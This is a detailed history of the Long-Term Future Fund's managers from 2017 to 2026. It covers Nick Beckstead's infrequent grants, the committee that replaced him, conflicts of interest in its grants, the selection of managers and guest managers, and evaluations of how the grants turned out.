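# The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026

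## What the fund was, and Nick Beckstead's time as sole manager (2017–2018)

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pool of donated money from which a handful of managers made grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-run future. It opened in February 2017 and closed in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the announcement of its successor, reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Its remit was broad, but in later years most of the money went to work on risks from advanced AI. Few others were making grants in that area when the fund began, according to the managers' closing notice, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

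The fund came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and time can do the most good. Many of them hold some version of longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the distant future matter a great deal, since most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists tend to give high priority to existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

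The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in the UK and the US, proposed the donation platform EA Funds in early 2017, in *Introducing the EA Funds*, and launched it within weeks. There were four funds: global health and development, animal welfare, the "far future" (soon renamed the Long-Term Future Fund) and effective altruism community building. Donors chose how to split a gift among the four, with one payment and one tax receipt. Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the arrangement to mutual funds. Donors could decide which cause mattered most and leave a specialist to find good charities with funding gaps that nobody else would fill.

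The money legally belonged to CEA as soon as a donor gave it. A manager recommended grants, and CEA's trustees had to approve each one before CEA paid it.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder in the field. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it, and most of the $7 billion it has given away came from their fortune, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. All the first fund managers worked there or at GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of. Elie Hassenfeld managed the global health fund, Lewis Bollard the animal welfare fund, and Nick Beckstead the other two.

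### The case for Beckstead

Beckstead was a philosopher by training. According to the biographical entry *Nick Beckstead*, many people credit his doctoral dissertation as an important early contribution to longtermism. By 2017 he was a trustee of CEA and a program officer at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on global catastrophic risks. He had also spent several years advising a large private donor through the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund (an account that holds charitable money until an adviser recommends where to send it). The group was an early backer of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, Charity Entrepreneurship and Founders Pledge.

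Vaughan called this a strong track record. One reader of *Introducing the EA Funds* disagreed, calling the case for Beckstead "entirely speculative based on shared values and judgment" because nobody had shown that the grants had turned out well. That criticism seems partly fair. The survival of these young organisations is some evidence of good judgment, but it falls well short of measuring what the grants achieved.

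CEA had three reasons for wanting Open Philanthropy staff as fund managers. Nobody knew how much money would come in, and program officers were already studying the field, so little of their time would be wasted if the fund stayed small. Several of the best candidates CEA could think of also worked there. Finally, program officers knew what Open Philanthropy was about to fund, so they were well placed to see what it would leave out.

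The premise of the appointment was that Beckstead would make grants he wanted to make but could not make at Open Philanthropy. For example, Vaughan said, a project might be too odd or risky for Open Philanthropy's reputation, or too small or urgent for its approval process. Or Open Philanthropy might already be funding as large a share of an organisation's budget as it was willing to.

If such grants ran out, the manager could give to a charity that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Open Philanthropy could then reduce its own giving to that charity by the same amount. The donor would in effect have given the money to Open Philanthropy, and the gift would do about as much good as the last dollar the foundation ever spent. Vaughan thought this was a very good worst case. A commenter called Larks was less sure of the point, and asked under what circumstances the money would "end up going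 somewhere different".

Others worried that Beckstead had too much power. One commenter on the first proposal observed that he now had a hand in two or three of the main sources of money for effective altruist organisations, so an organisation like CEA had far more reason to persuade him than anybody else. CEA accepted that the arrangement was not ideal in the long run. Vaughan wrote that if the platform outlived its three-month trial, at most half of the managers should be Open Philanthropy program officers.

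### One grant, then a growing balance

The first grant fitted the premise well. Andrew Critch had just created the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to give researchers on existential risk administrative and technical help faster than a university could. He asked for $50,000. On 21 March 2017 the fund paid BERI $14,838.02, which was all the money the fund had, and Beckstead found the rest from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund. He explained briefly in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) that the idea made sense to him, that he knew Critch and believed Critch could do it, and that he could check in a year or two whether it had helped. He had not looked hard at whether someone else would pay, because he saw himself as the natural first person to ask.

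Soon afterwards, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* (2017) asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 for the new organisation's core team and a collaboration with a Berkeley research centre, and Open Philanthropy made a grant for that work. This can be read as a seed grant helping a new project reach the point where it could attract other funding. It also shows how quickly a project that Beckstead liked could get funding from the larger funder.

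After that, the fund made no grants for about sixteen months, while donations kept arriving. Donors had given the four funds a total of $724,292 by early May 2017, according to the EA Newsletter (2017). A series of cryptocurrency donations followed at the end of the year.

Henry Stanley, a donor, raised concerns in January 2018 in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*. The four funds held about $1.1 million in cash, $348,167 of it in the Long-Term Future Fund, with no commitment about when they would pay any of it out. A commenter calculated that the long-term fund still had 95 percent of all the money it had ever received, compared with 18 percent for the animal welfare fund. CEA replied that managers had "a great deal of discretion" over timing and tended to pay out in large, infrequent chunks.

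Stanley made a fuller argument in April. In a survey at the end of 2017, effective altruist organisations had estimated that receiving a donation a year late cost them 12 percent of its value, on average. At that rate, a year's delay on $348,167 would cost the recipients the equivalent of about $42,000, though Stanley found the rate surprisingly high for organisations with so much funding available. He wanted payouts every three months or so, low-risk investments in the meantime, and honesty about how much time the managers had. He also worried that the longer a fund held a donation, the further the manager's plans might drift from what the donor had meant to support.

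The harshest criticism came from Evan Gaensbauer in July 2018. Gaensbauer had earlier suggested, in a comment under *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, that the funds were suffering more from neglect than mismanagement, and that CEA should appoint more managers. By July, according to CEA's published figures, the long-term fund held more than $1 million and the community fund almost $600,000. Each had made only one grant, and the community fund's was about $83,000 to EA Sweden. Hassenfeld had paid out $1.5 million in April, and Bollard $750,000 over March and April. Both had day jobs similar to Beckstead's, so his job could not fully explain why his funds had made so few grants. CEA staff had promised news within a couple of weeks, but three months later there was none. Gaensbauer advised people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until CEA produced a plan or more managers, and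 at least one monthly donor said they would cancel.

Some of the figures were wrong, through no fault of the critics. In August, the Centre for Effective Altruism explained in *EA Funds* (2018) that the March balances had included money it expected but had not yet received. Some large "donations" from the previous December also turned out to be entries made by people trying out the website. The animal welfare fund was the worst affected, with over $500,000 in such entries. The correction changes little for the long-term fund. Beckstead's last round emptied it at $917,002, so "more than $1 million" had been somewhat high, but before that round he had still paid out less than 2 percent of the money he would eventually grant from it.

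CEA also admitted that early in 2018 it had moved staff off EA Funds and onto other projects, and regretted not having told anyone.

### Beckstead's reply

In an April 2018 update, Beckstead had said that he was a few months behind his unpublished schedule and expected to spend all the money by July. He would not consider unsolicited proposals from small new projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because he had no time to vet them properly. He worried less about wasting money than about weak projects doing damage. They might represent important ideas badly, or fail and then linger, keeping better projects out of the same niche. He referred small applicants to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, and planned to make grants from his two funds about once a year.

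In July, answering Gaensbauer, he added that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where the budget was larger and his time went further. In October 2017, for example, the foundation gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that works on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists Beckstead as the investigator. The grant was about four times the total he would pay out of the long-term fund in 2018. One commenter suspected that Bollard often had more good grants than Open Philanthropy would fund, while Beckstead could usually persuade his colleagues to fund his. If so, that would explain the difference between the two men's funds better than idleness does.

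But small projects then had nowhere to apply for funding. EA Grants was not accepting applications when Gaensbauer looked, and gave no date for reopening. Donors also had some reason to expect grants to newer organisations, because the fund's web page said that the manager had a record of backing them and that this was "likely to continue". Beckstead said he regretted the wording and that "may" would have been better than "likely". He said the balance between new and established groups had been an open question at the launch, and he had since come across fewer promising newcomers than he expected.

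Critics were largely unpersuaded by the argument about vetting. One wrote that a person without time to assess applications should not be running the fund, or should pay someone else to do it. Beckstead partly agreed, writing that a manager with more time would probably be preferable if CEA could find one with suitable qualifications, and that the possibility was "under consideration". This was a guarded answer, since by CEA's later account he had told the charity in April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors had begun in late May. Gaensbauer's post therefore cannot have caused the resignation, though it probably made a quiet handover impossible.

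### The last round

Beckstead recommended the final grants in July 2018, and CEA paid them in August. They went to four organisations already well known to the fund's likely donors: MIRI; CEA itself; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists the amounts.

| Recipient | Grant from the LTFF | Share of the round |
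|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | 53% |
| CFAR | $174,021 | 19% |
| CEA | $162,537 | 18% |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | 10% |
| Total | $917,002 | 100% |

Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's number of staff, but gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had shown more interest in the long-term fund than in the community fund. He treated the two funds as one, and CEA and 80,000 Hours received money from both.

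Beckstead wrote that the recipients were much less short of funds than they used to be, so he made the unusual suggestion that they use the money to save their employees time, for example by paying for better electronics or childcare. They could instead raise salaries or spend it on something else. He left out universities because their rules make this kind of spending hard. The head of operations at an Oxford research institute agreed that the institute could not have paid for staff childcare. CEA's share was instead for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities.

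The idea is sensible. If a researcher's hour is worth far more than a babysitter's, a charity that refuses to pay the babysitter saves money but loses more valuable research time. But donors who had waited more than a year reacted badly to this answer, and one anonymous critic wondered whether the few lines of explanation were a joke. The donors had given to the fund so that an expert could find things they would not have found themselves, and many of them would have thought of MIRI first.

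The grants to CEA raised another difficulty, because Beckstead was a trustee of CEA and CEA's trustees approved the grants. Vaughan had disclosed the trusteeship at the launch, but had named CEA as a possible recipient only of the community fund. CEA ended up getting almost three times as much from the long-term fund as from the community fund. Gaensbauer did not doubt Beckstead's good faith, but thought that paying the same organisations from both funds made it unclear what each fund was for.

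In his resignation statement, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published that August, Beckstead wrote that the original plan was for him to fund what Open Philanthropy could not, without spending much extra time on it. He had found fewer such grants than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in these areas grew so fast. He had mainly wanted to increase his existing grants there but could not, which was a large part of the reason for the last round. He could have looked for other opportunities, but thought his time was better spent at Open Philanthropy, especially as funders with smaller budgets and more time were arriving. He named BERI, at first his only grantee, as one of these funders.

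By then CEA was looking for managers who had the community's respect, had some experience of funding at moderate scale, and could make grants at least about twice a year. It planned to try a committee, and one took over that autumn, with Beckstead as an advisor. He had asked for successors who could not make most of their grants by other means and would therefore find the fund worth real attention. He hoped they would bring a wider range of views and that the work would give other people a chance to build a record as grantmakers.

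## The first committee of managers (2018–2020)

In October 2018, CEA announced the committee of five that replaced Beckstead. Matt Fallshaw was the chair, and the other managers were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an advisor, alongside a new advisor, Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation, another effective altruist charity.

All five managers had other work. Fallshaw had co-founded Bellroy, which makes wallets and bags, and founded the software firm Trike Apps. He divided his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne. Habryka ran LessWrong, a website for discussing how to reason well and how to make advanced AI safe. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was about to join the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new policy research centre at Georgetown University. Wage had spent years "earning to give", taking well-paid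 work in order to donate much of the income. He also joined the new committee of the community-building fund, which had been renamed the EA Meta Fund. Zhu had co-founded a software company.

CEA expected a team to spend more hours finding and checking grants than one person could, and to have time to publish fuller explanations. Five people would also hold a wider range of views and know more potential applicants, and more of the community would learn how to make grants. CEA thought the main danger was that a team would fail to agree, so it let each committee try its own way of deciding. The arrangement was a pilot, with payouts every November, February and June. Hassenfeld continued to manage the global health fund alone, as "something of a control group".

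### A question of expertise

One commenter on the announcement asked which of the managers was an expert researcher. A foundation deciding whether to fund work on a vaccine would need more than enthusiasm for the goal and trust in the applicant, so it would ask specialists whether the methods could succeed and whether another team was already trying them. The commenter argued that the advisors did not provide this expertise either, since Beckstead's doctorate was in philosophy and Vollmer's background was in medicine and economics.

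Fallshaw replied that he had followed the field for more than ten years, had served on MIRI's board from 2014 until recently, and spent nearly half his time on MIRI projects. He had picked the others, in consultation with CEA, for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, among other things. When the managers did not know enough to judge an application, they would ask the advisors or outside experts.

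This answer was more about networks than research records, and it did not satisfy the critic. Expert review of every research proposal would have been expensive for grants of $20,000 or $30,000, and many recipients had not yet produced much to review. But the criticism had some basis, because the deciding evidence in the committee's published explanations was very often a reference from somebody the managers trusted.

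The managers kept the application period for their first round very short because they wanted to finish before the end-of-year giving season, as they explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018). This left them barely enough time to collect references. More than 50 small projects applied, and the managers granted $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available. MIRI received $40,000, and Ought, a non-profit that tries to put ideas from AI safety research into practice, received $10,000. The rest went to a summer school on AI safety, a meeting of AI safety researchers in Montreal and an online forecasting community that Ozzie Gooen was building.

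The managers thought they could make good use of about $2 million a year, and guessed that 60 percent of it would go to established organisations. Habryka told donors in December that he expected those organisations to get half. Their actual share was much lower than either guess.

### April 2019, grant by grant

The next round was nine times as large, mainly because of one unexpected donation of about $715,000. It arrived after applications had been open for a month, and the managers reopened the round for two more weeks. They then voted independently and talked until they agreed on an allocation. They made 21 grants worth $875,150, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).

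The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote the explanation for it, if they had time. Sorting the grants by writer therefore roughly shows who championed each one.

| Writer | Grants | Amount | Share | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | 13 | $601,000 | 69% | Forecasting, rationality training, newcomers to AI safety |
| Wage | 4 | $166,250 | 19% | Biosecurity, academic researchers, Ought |
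| Zhu | 3 | $90,000 | 10% | Theoretical AI safety |
| Toner | 1 | $17,900 | 2% | Careers in AI governance |

Toner's one grant paid for a two-day workshop for Europeans considering careers in AI governance. Wage wrote a few sentences on each of his grants, which funded a biosecurity summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, a researcher who ran role-playing exercises about AI strategy, a Harvard postdoc on the psychology of longtermism, and, again, Ought.

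Zhu backed three independent researchers with $30,000 each. They were working on what people around MIRI call deconfusion, getting clear about basic concepts before trying to solve problems with them. One was studying how ecosystems survive mutations, in the hope of learning how an AI system could explore safely. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons each time: the research directions were promising, he had learned a lot from talking to the person, and researchers at MIRI would assess the work.

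Habryka's grants were more varied. Three forecasting projects received $167,000 in total, including $70,000 for Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events. Other grants went to people and places in the rationality community, the social circle around LessWrong and CFAR. One of these was Kocherga, a café and events space in Moscow. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety.

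Habryka wrote more than the other managers, and more of what he wrote was criticism of the people he was funding. He thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, so he tried to give his real reasons even when he could have given more defensible ones. CFAR got $150,000, the largest grant of the round, though he listed many worries about it, including that its founding staff had left, it was struggling to attract talented people, and its current staff did not seem excited by its introductory workshops. He recommended the grant partly because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser while it investigated its own mistakes in a community dispute, and without the money it might have had to let many of its staff go.

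Managers sometimes recommended grants for research they doubted, as Habryka did with $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student. Turner was working on how to measure an AI system's impact on its surroundings, so that designers could limit it. Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the subject but thought the research very unlikely to solve the central problems. He deferred to other researchers who were enthusiastic, and wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant without them. Turner got another $30,000 in January 2020, when Habryka was still sceptical of the approach but "substantially more open" to it.

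The table also overstates Habryka's control, because the manager who explained a grant did not decide on it alone. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), he explained eight of the 13 grants but said he might not have made three of them, worth $134,715, if he had been deciding alone. Other managers had been more enthusiastic about those grants, but he had more time to write. He also drafted the explanations for both rounds with Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong. Still, whoever writes most of the published explanations has a lot of influence over what future applicants think the fund wants.

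One reader called the April explanations more transparent than a typical GiveWell report. Another calculated that 20 of the managers' 23 recommended projects, worth 73 percent of the money, would have found no other funder, simply by assuming this of everything except the three general grants to CFAR, MIRI and Ought. The estimate was too high. One forecasting project already had money from BERI and EA Grants, EA Grants had considered funding a research camp on the list, and private donors soon paid for two more of the projects.

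### Two grants CEA did not make

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) had initially announced 23 recommendations worth $923,150, all subject to checks by CEA. Two worth $48,000 dropped out.

Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor, had asked for $20,000 to spend a year on new projects, including ways to prevent burnout among people working on existential risk. CEA found that the request did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. Lee revised it and the managers recommended it again in the following round, but CEA judged that the new version was outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application then funded it.

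The other recommendation attracted more criticism. Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 competitors at two mathematics olympiads. The book is a long fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Habryka argued that many capable people had come to work on the long-term future through the book, that olympiad competitors were unusually able and had not yet settled on a career, and that the organisers were experienced in protecting minors. He knew little about Yagudin's team and called this the weakest part of the case. Several commenters thought the evidence too thin. A private donor took over the grant before CEA had decided whether to approve it.

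The same thing happened in August, when the managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR and a private donor paid before CEA had finished its checks. In these cases, CEA's power over grants mostly affected whose money the recipient got.

### Friends and housemates

The managers knew many of the people they funded. CEA had chosen them partly for their wide personal networks, but these connections made some of the grants awkward to defend.

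Zhu's case was the most striking. One of his three researchers in April had co-founded a software company with him and been its chief technology officer. In August he wrote up four grants and disclosed a personal tie in three. Stag Lynn, who received $23,000 to build up technical skills, was living with Zhu at the time and doing odd jobs for him. Roam Research, a note-taking software start-up whose chief executive was a friend and former housemate of Zhu's, received $10,000. The third recipient was a friend from university. Over the two rounds Zhu wrote up $173,000 of grants, of which $83,000 went to people or companies he had disclosed ties to.

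Habryka also had conflicts of interest. He lived in the same group house as Connor Flexman, who got $20,000 for research in April, and he was technically an employee of CFAR because it handled some of LessWrong's operations. He disclosed both and listed the shared house among his reasons for hesitating over Flexman's grant.

Disclosing conflicts of interest let donors see them but did not remove them. For Lynn's grant, Zhu added comments from Habryka, who had also met Lynn and thought well of him. These comments were better than no second opinion, but they still came from a colleague assessing an acquaintance. Some donors asked about conflicts in a survey in early 2020, and EA Funds began writing a policy with stricter rules for grants to managers' acquaintances. By the time the Long-Term Future Fund published *September 2020* (2020), managers were sitting out both the discussion and the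 vote when the fund considered their own employers.

### Departures and replacements

Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and Wage became chair. According to another manager, Fallshaw gave lack of time as his only reason. His work for Bellroy and MIRI was growing, and the fund had probably taken more time than he expected. One donor complained that the funds seemed to get new staff more often than they made grants. Another donor thought this unfair, since only one of the five managers had left.

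Zhu left early in 2020. The fund announced the departure only that September and gave no reason. Habryka stayed but did less. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted his plans for longer explanations, and that he was cutting his hours because he had become less excited about how much good the fund could do at the margin.

Wage then appointed two new managers after a search in which he consulted his colleagues and the advisors. Adam Gleave, a former quantitative trader, was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley, and had published several papers on machine learning and safety. Asya Bergal wrote summaries of technical papers for an AI safety newsletter and was a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. Each served a trial round, Gleave in March and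 Bergal in July, before becoming permanent.

The fund had looked for people with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research because it wanted to evaluate grants in that area more carefully. It had just lost Zhu and expected more good applications in the area. The managers thus came close to conceding the point that the commenter had made to Fallshaw two years earlier, although they did not present it that way.

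The advisors also changed. Nicole Ross of CEA, who had worked on EA Grants, became an advisor, and Vollmer moved to CEA in 2020 as head of EA Funds.

The newcomers brought somewhat different standards. Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for independent research because he thought most people did better work inside an organisation. By contrast, the three researchers Zhu had backed in April were all independent. Bergal was the main advocate of the largest grant of late 2020, which gave Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind, up to $150,000 for a doctorate comparing the development of human intelligence with that of advanced AI.

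Gleave also handled the fund's first anonymous grant, up to $40,000 for a doctoral student. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) explains that, to make up for the lost transparency, he asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, to review it. The commenter had wanted this kind of outside review in 2018, but the fund used it here because the public could not judge the grant.

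### How much went to organisations

In July 2018 established organisations had received all the grant money. The committee gave them a much smaller share, though that share did not fall steadily. The table counts only unrestricted or general support. Where the fund's own total differs from the sum of the listed grants, the table uses the sum.

| Round | Total | General support for organisations | Share | Share written up by Habryka |
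|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $95,500 | $50,000 | 52% | Unsigned |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | $250,000 | 29% | 69% |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | $0 | 0% | 66% |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | $0 | 0% | 100% |
| April 2020 | $552,900 | $200,000 | 36% | 25% |
| September 2020 | $394,200 | $50,000 | 13% | 49% |
| November 2020 | $505,497 | $0 | 0% | 37% |

Over the whole period, general support came to $550,000 out of $3.3 million, or about a sixth. Some of the figures for individual rounds depend heavily on one donor's decision or on how grants are classified. If the private donor had not stepped in for CFAR in August 2019, the share for that round would have been 27 percent instead of zero. In September 2020, only the $50,000 for the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting methods in the US, was explicitly unrestricted. But CHAI and AI Impacts received $75,000 each,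 and Habryka had judged CHAI's grant mainly as general support, even though CHAI planned to hire an engineer with it. Counting both grants as general support raises that round's share to 51 percent.

In November 2019 the recipients included a therapist for people working on the long-term future, a parliamentary group for future generations in Britain and a novelist. Habryka (2019) wrote all 15 grant explanations, which were short because the managers had been busy with internal restructuring and discussions of the fund's scope. Because he wrote them all, readers can't tell from that round which managers wanted which grants.

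The rebound in April 2020 came from the two largest institutional grants of the year, $100,000 each to 80,000 Hours and MIRI. Wage argued for the grant to 80,000 Hours, which had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of other funders. Toner, who was best known for small policy grants, argued for the one to MIRI. She acknowledged that much of MIRI's research was secret and hard to evaluate, but pointed to its staff's record and to a paper that a leading philosophy journal had accepted.

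By September the managers had decided to specialise in grants to individuals and small projects. They argued that ordinary donors could not easily give to a lone researcher and that Open Philanthropy was less active in small grants. In the 2020 survey, donors rated their willingness to recommend the fund at 6.5 out of 10 on average, though some gave low scores only because their friends had no interest in longtermism. Some were surprised by how much went to AI risk, and some wanted more grants to established, reputable institutions.

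The November 2020 round drew three times as many applications as the previous one and twice as many good ones, which the managers attributed mainly to better advertising. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, Bergal later counted 211 applications and 34 grants totaling about $1.3 million for the year.

### How the early grants turned out

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, made the first outside attempt to find out whether the grants had worked. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. To keep the evaluation quick, Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, followed up with a few of them, and judged whether the project had achieved its stated purpose or something of similar value.

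| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants therefore did at least as well as expected, or 11 of 17 if the six obscure ones are left out. But those six received more than a third of the money, and a lack of search results is weak evidence of failure. Sempere followed up on some grants and found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

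The grant to Robert Miles was one of the clear successes. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere could not tell whether any viewers had become researchers or donors as a result. Kocherga did as well as expected, but that judgement rested largely on its organiser's own statement that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became self-supporting.

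Sempere was not fully independent of the fund. Gooen, who suggested the study, had received $90,000 in the two rounds under review, and Sempere had received $41,337 in November 2020, partly to work with Gooen. Sempere left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Outsiders could not check most of the individual verdicts, which stayed private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed.

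Readers disagreed about whether the results were good. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent and found it a little disappointing, but possibly right for a fund that practises hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes are meant to make up for many failures. One commenter's first reaction was that so many grants had gone well that the fund might not be taking enough risks, though the commenter was not sure this view would survive another hour's thought. Counting successes cannot settle the question, because it gives a modest success the same weight as an enormous one. The more useful finding for a grantmaker was probably that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than those who had not.

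## Asya Bergal's term as chair and the guest managers (2021–2023)

The fund had never had a standard way of choosing its managers or a fixed term for them. Between December 2020 and February 2021, EA Funds ran a single, more formal appointment round for the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and the community-building fund, by then called the EA Infrastructure Fund. It was short of people because the November 2020 grant round had brought a record number of applications and several managers across the three funds expected to leave soon for other projects.

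### A private search

EA Funds described the selection process when it announced the results in 2021. It first asked existing managers, trustees and advisors to nominate people, and the nominees could suggest others. Sixty-six new candidates applied across the three funds, and some existing managers reapplied. Candidates took work tests or submitted suitable work they had already written, such as for a job application to Open Philanthropy. The tests asked them to evaluate a grant and to propose projects the fund could help start, because EA Funds wanted managers to do more than wait for applications. Candidates for chair also wrote a strategy for the fund. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing whose it was. Interviews and reference checks followed.

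The committee that made the decisions consisted of Vollmer, as head of EA Funds, and three CEA trustees (Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Beckstead). They found it hard to weigh the tests against the references. A good candidate might test badly on an off day, but relying on informal references could produce an echo chamber. They compromised between the two and admitted they were not sure this was right. Appointments were for two years, with the March and April 2021 grant round as a trial.

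The LTFF's new permanent team consisted of Bergal (chair), Habryka and Gleave, all of whom were already managers. None of the 66 new candidates became a permanent manager at this stage. Wage gave up the chair and became an advisor, alongside Beckstead and Ross. Toner left. EA Funds thanked the outgoing managers but did not explain the individual departures. The permanent team had shrunk from five to three just as the March round set another record for applications. EA Funds said it would appoint more managers over the coming months. Managers had been volunteers until then, but could now claim $40 an hour.

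EA Funds defended the private search by saying that managers controlled large sums and saw sensitive information, so it wanted people whose records it could check. It also believed that managers with wide networks did better work, and that a public search would take more of everybody's time. As evidence, it reported that people recommended to it directly had done substantially better on the anonymous tests than people suggested by other candidates or community members. This gives only limited support for a private search, because all the candidates had come through somebody's network and the comparison can't show how strangers would have done.

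One commenter accepted the private search for permanent managers but wanted a public form for people interested in temporary posts. EA Funds replied that if 200 people each spent an hour on such a form, that would be 200 hours spent to fill perhaps five posts of about 50 hours each. The commenter then suggested a ten-minute form, with an hour-long application only for the best 10 to 30. With 200 applicants, that would take about 65 hours at most. EA Funds agreed the idea made sense but said it would first need a faster and more reliable way to screen people.

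The other main objection, as in 2018, was about expertise. A commenter was uneasy that most of the managers seemed to be AI specialists when the fund presented itself as interested in a wider range of risks. The commenter wanted at least one manager who spent half their time on something else, such as biological or nuclear risk. EA Funds had already acknowledged the imbalance. It planned to get outside advice on other subjects, and tentatively preferred generalists to specialists in fields that produced few applications. It told the commenter that it agreed and would use the points in its internal discussions.

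### A chair with another employer

Bergal had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. This was awkward because EA Funds had said in the same announcement that it was useful to appoint people who did not already control grant money, such as a program officer's budget at a large foundation. Beckstead had made much the same point when he resigned. EA Funds wrote only that it had considered the implications and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides.

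Bergal's work on the fund also benefited Open Philanthropy. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, she wrote that reading applications had helped her see what people wanted to work on, and had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster. The main drawback for the fund was her limited time. She had agreed with her employer how many hours she would spend on the LTFF, which was one reason she did not work substantially more on it when applications multiplied. She also added a disclaimer to her grant explanations telling readers not to take the fund's decisions as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do.

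EA Funds had promised to publish its conflict-of-interest policy, and eventually posted a draft after a commenter asked again. The draft defined a conflict as any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgment or appear to, including romance, living together, and close friendships or working relationships. A manager with a conflict had to tell the chair and, by default, stay out of the discussion and the vote and give up access to the evaluation document. They could still give an opinion, as any outside reference might.

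If only a manager with a conflict of interest could judge an application well, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. Failing that, it preferred that manager's evaluation to none. The draft gave the example of a manager who lived with an AI safety applicant and was the only person who understood the research. The fund might still make the grant after careful discussion.

Under these rules Zhu would normally have sat out the decision on his housemate Stag Lynn. Zhu had disclosed that conflict in the published report, but the draft did not require managers to do so. Managers did disclose some recusals. In an early example, Evan Hubinger, one of the fund's temporary managers, stayed out of the vote and the final discussion on $60,000 for Adam Shimi, an independent AI safety researcher he worked with. Gleave's explanation of the grant still counted Hubinger's weekly mentoring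 as a point in its favour.

### The guest managers

Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, was one of the first guest managers, who each served for one or more grant rounds. EA Funds hoped to bring in different views, teach more people to make grants, and try out possible permanent managers. It also expected the guest managers to take up a lot of the chair's time, because somebody had to train them and colleagues had to check their recommendations.

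The announcement at first left out the guest managers' names. A commenter asked why they were secret, and someone who knew the names replied that they didn't know why either and would post them in 24 hours unless anybody objected. EA Funds explained that it had planned to publish the names in the payout report two months later and hadn't wanted to keep a list up to date. It then added the names of Daniel Eth, Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen, a former grantee.

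The three guest managers worked "under close supervision", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). It reported 27 grants worth $1,650,795, more than the fund had spent in all of 2020. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, also listed Luisa Rodriguez, who was a guest manager in June and July.

Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that he started as a guest manager around 15 January 2022. His first substantial case was a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. He wrote in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that he was broadly glad the site existed but had "grown more confused" about the value of the grant, partly because money had since become much scarcer.

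The same report named five guests serving in mid-2023, one of them Eth.

| Guest manager | Known service as guest | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Eth | From March 2021; also mid-2023 | Still reporting on grants in 2024 |
| Ozzie Gooen | From March 2021 | No known permanent post |
| Evan Hubinger | From March 2021 | Permanent manager; gone by mid-2023 |
| Luisa Rodriguez | June and July 2021 | No known permanent post |
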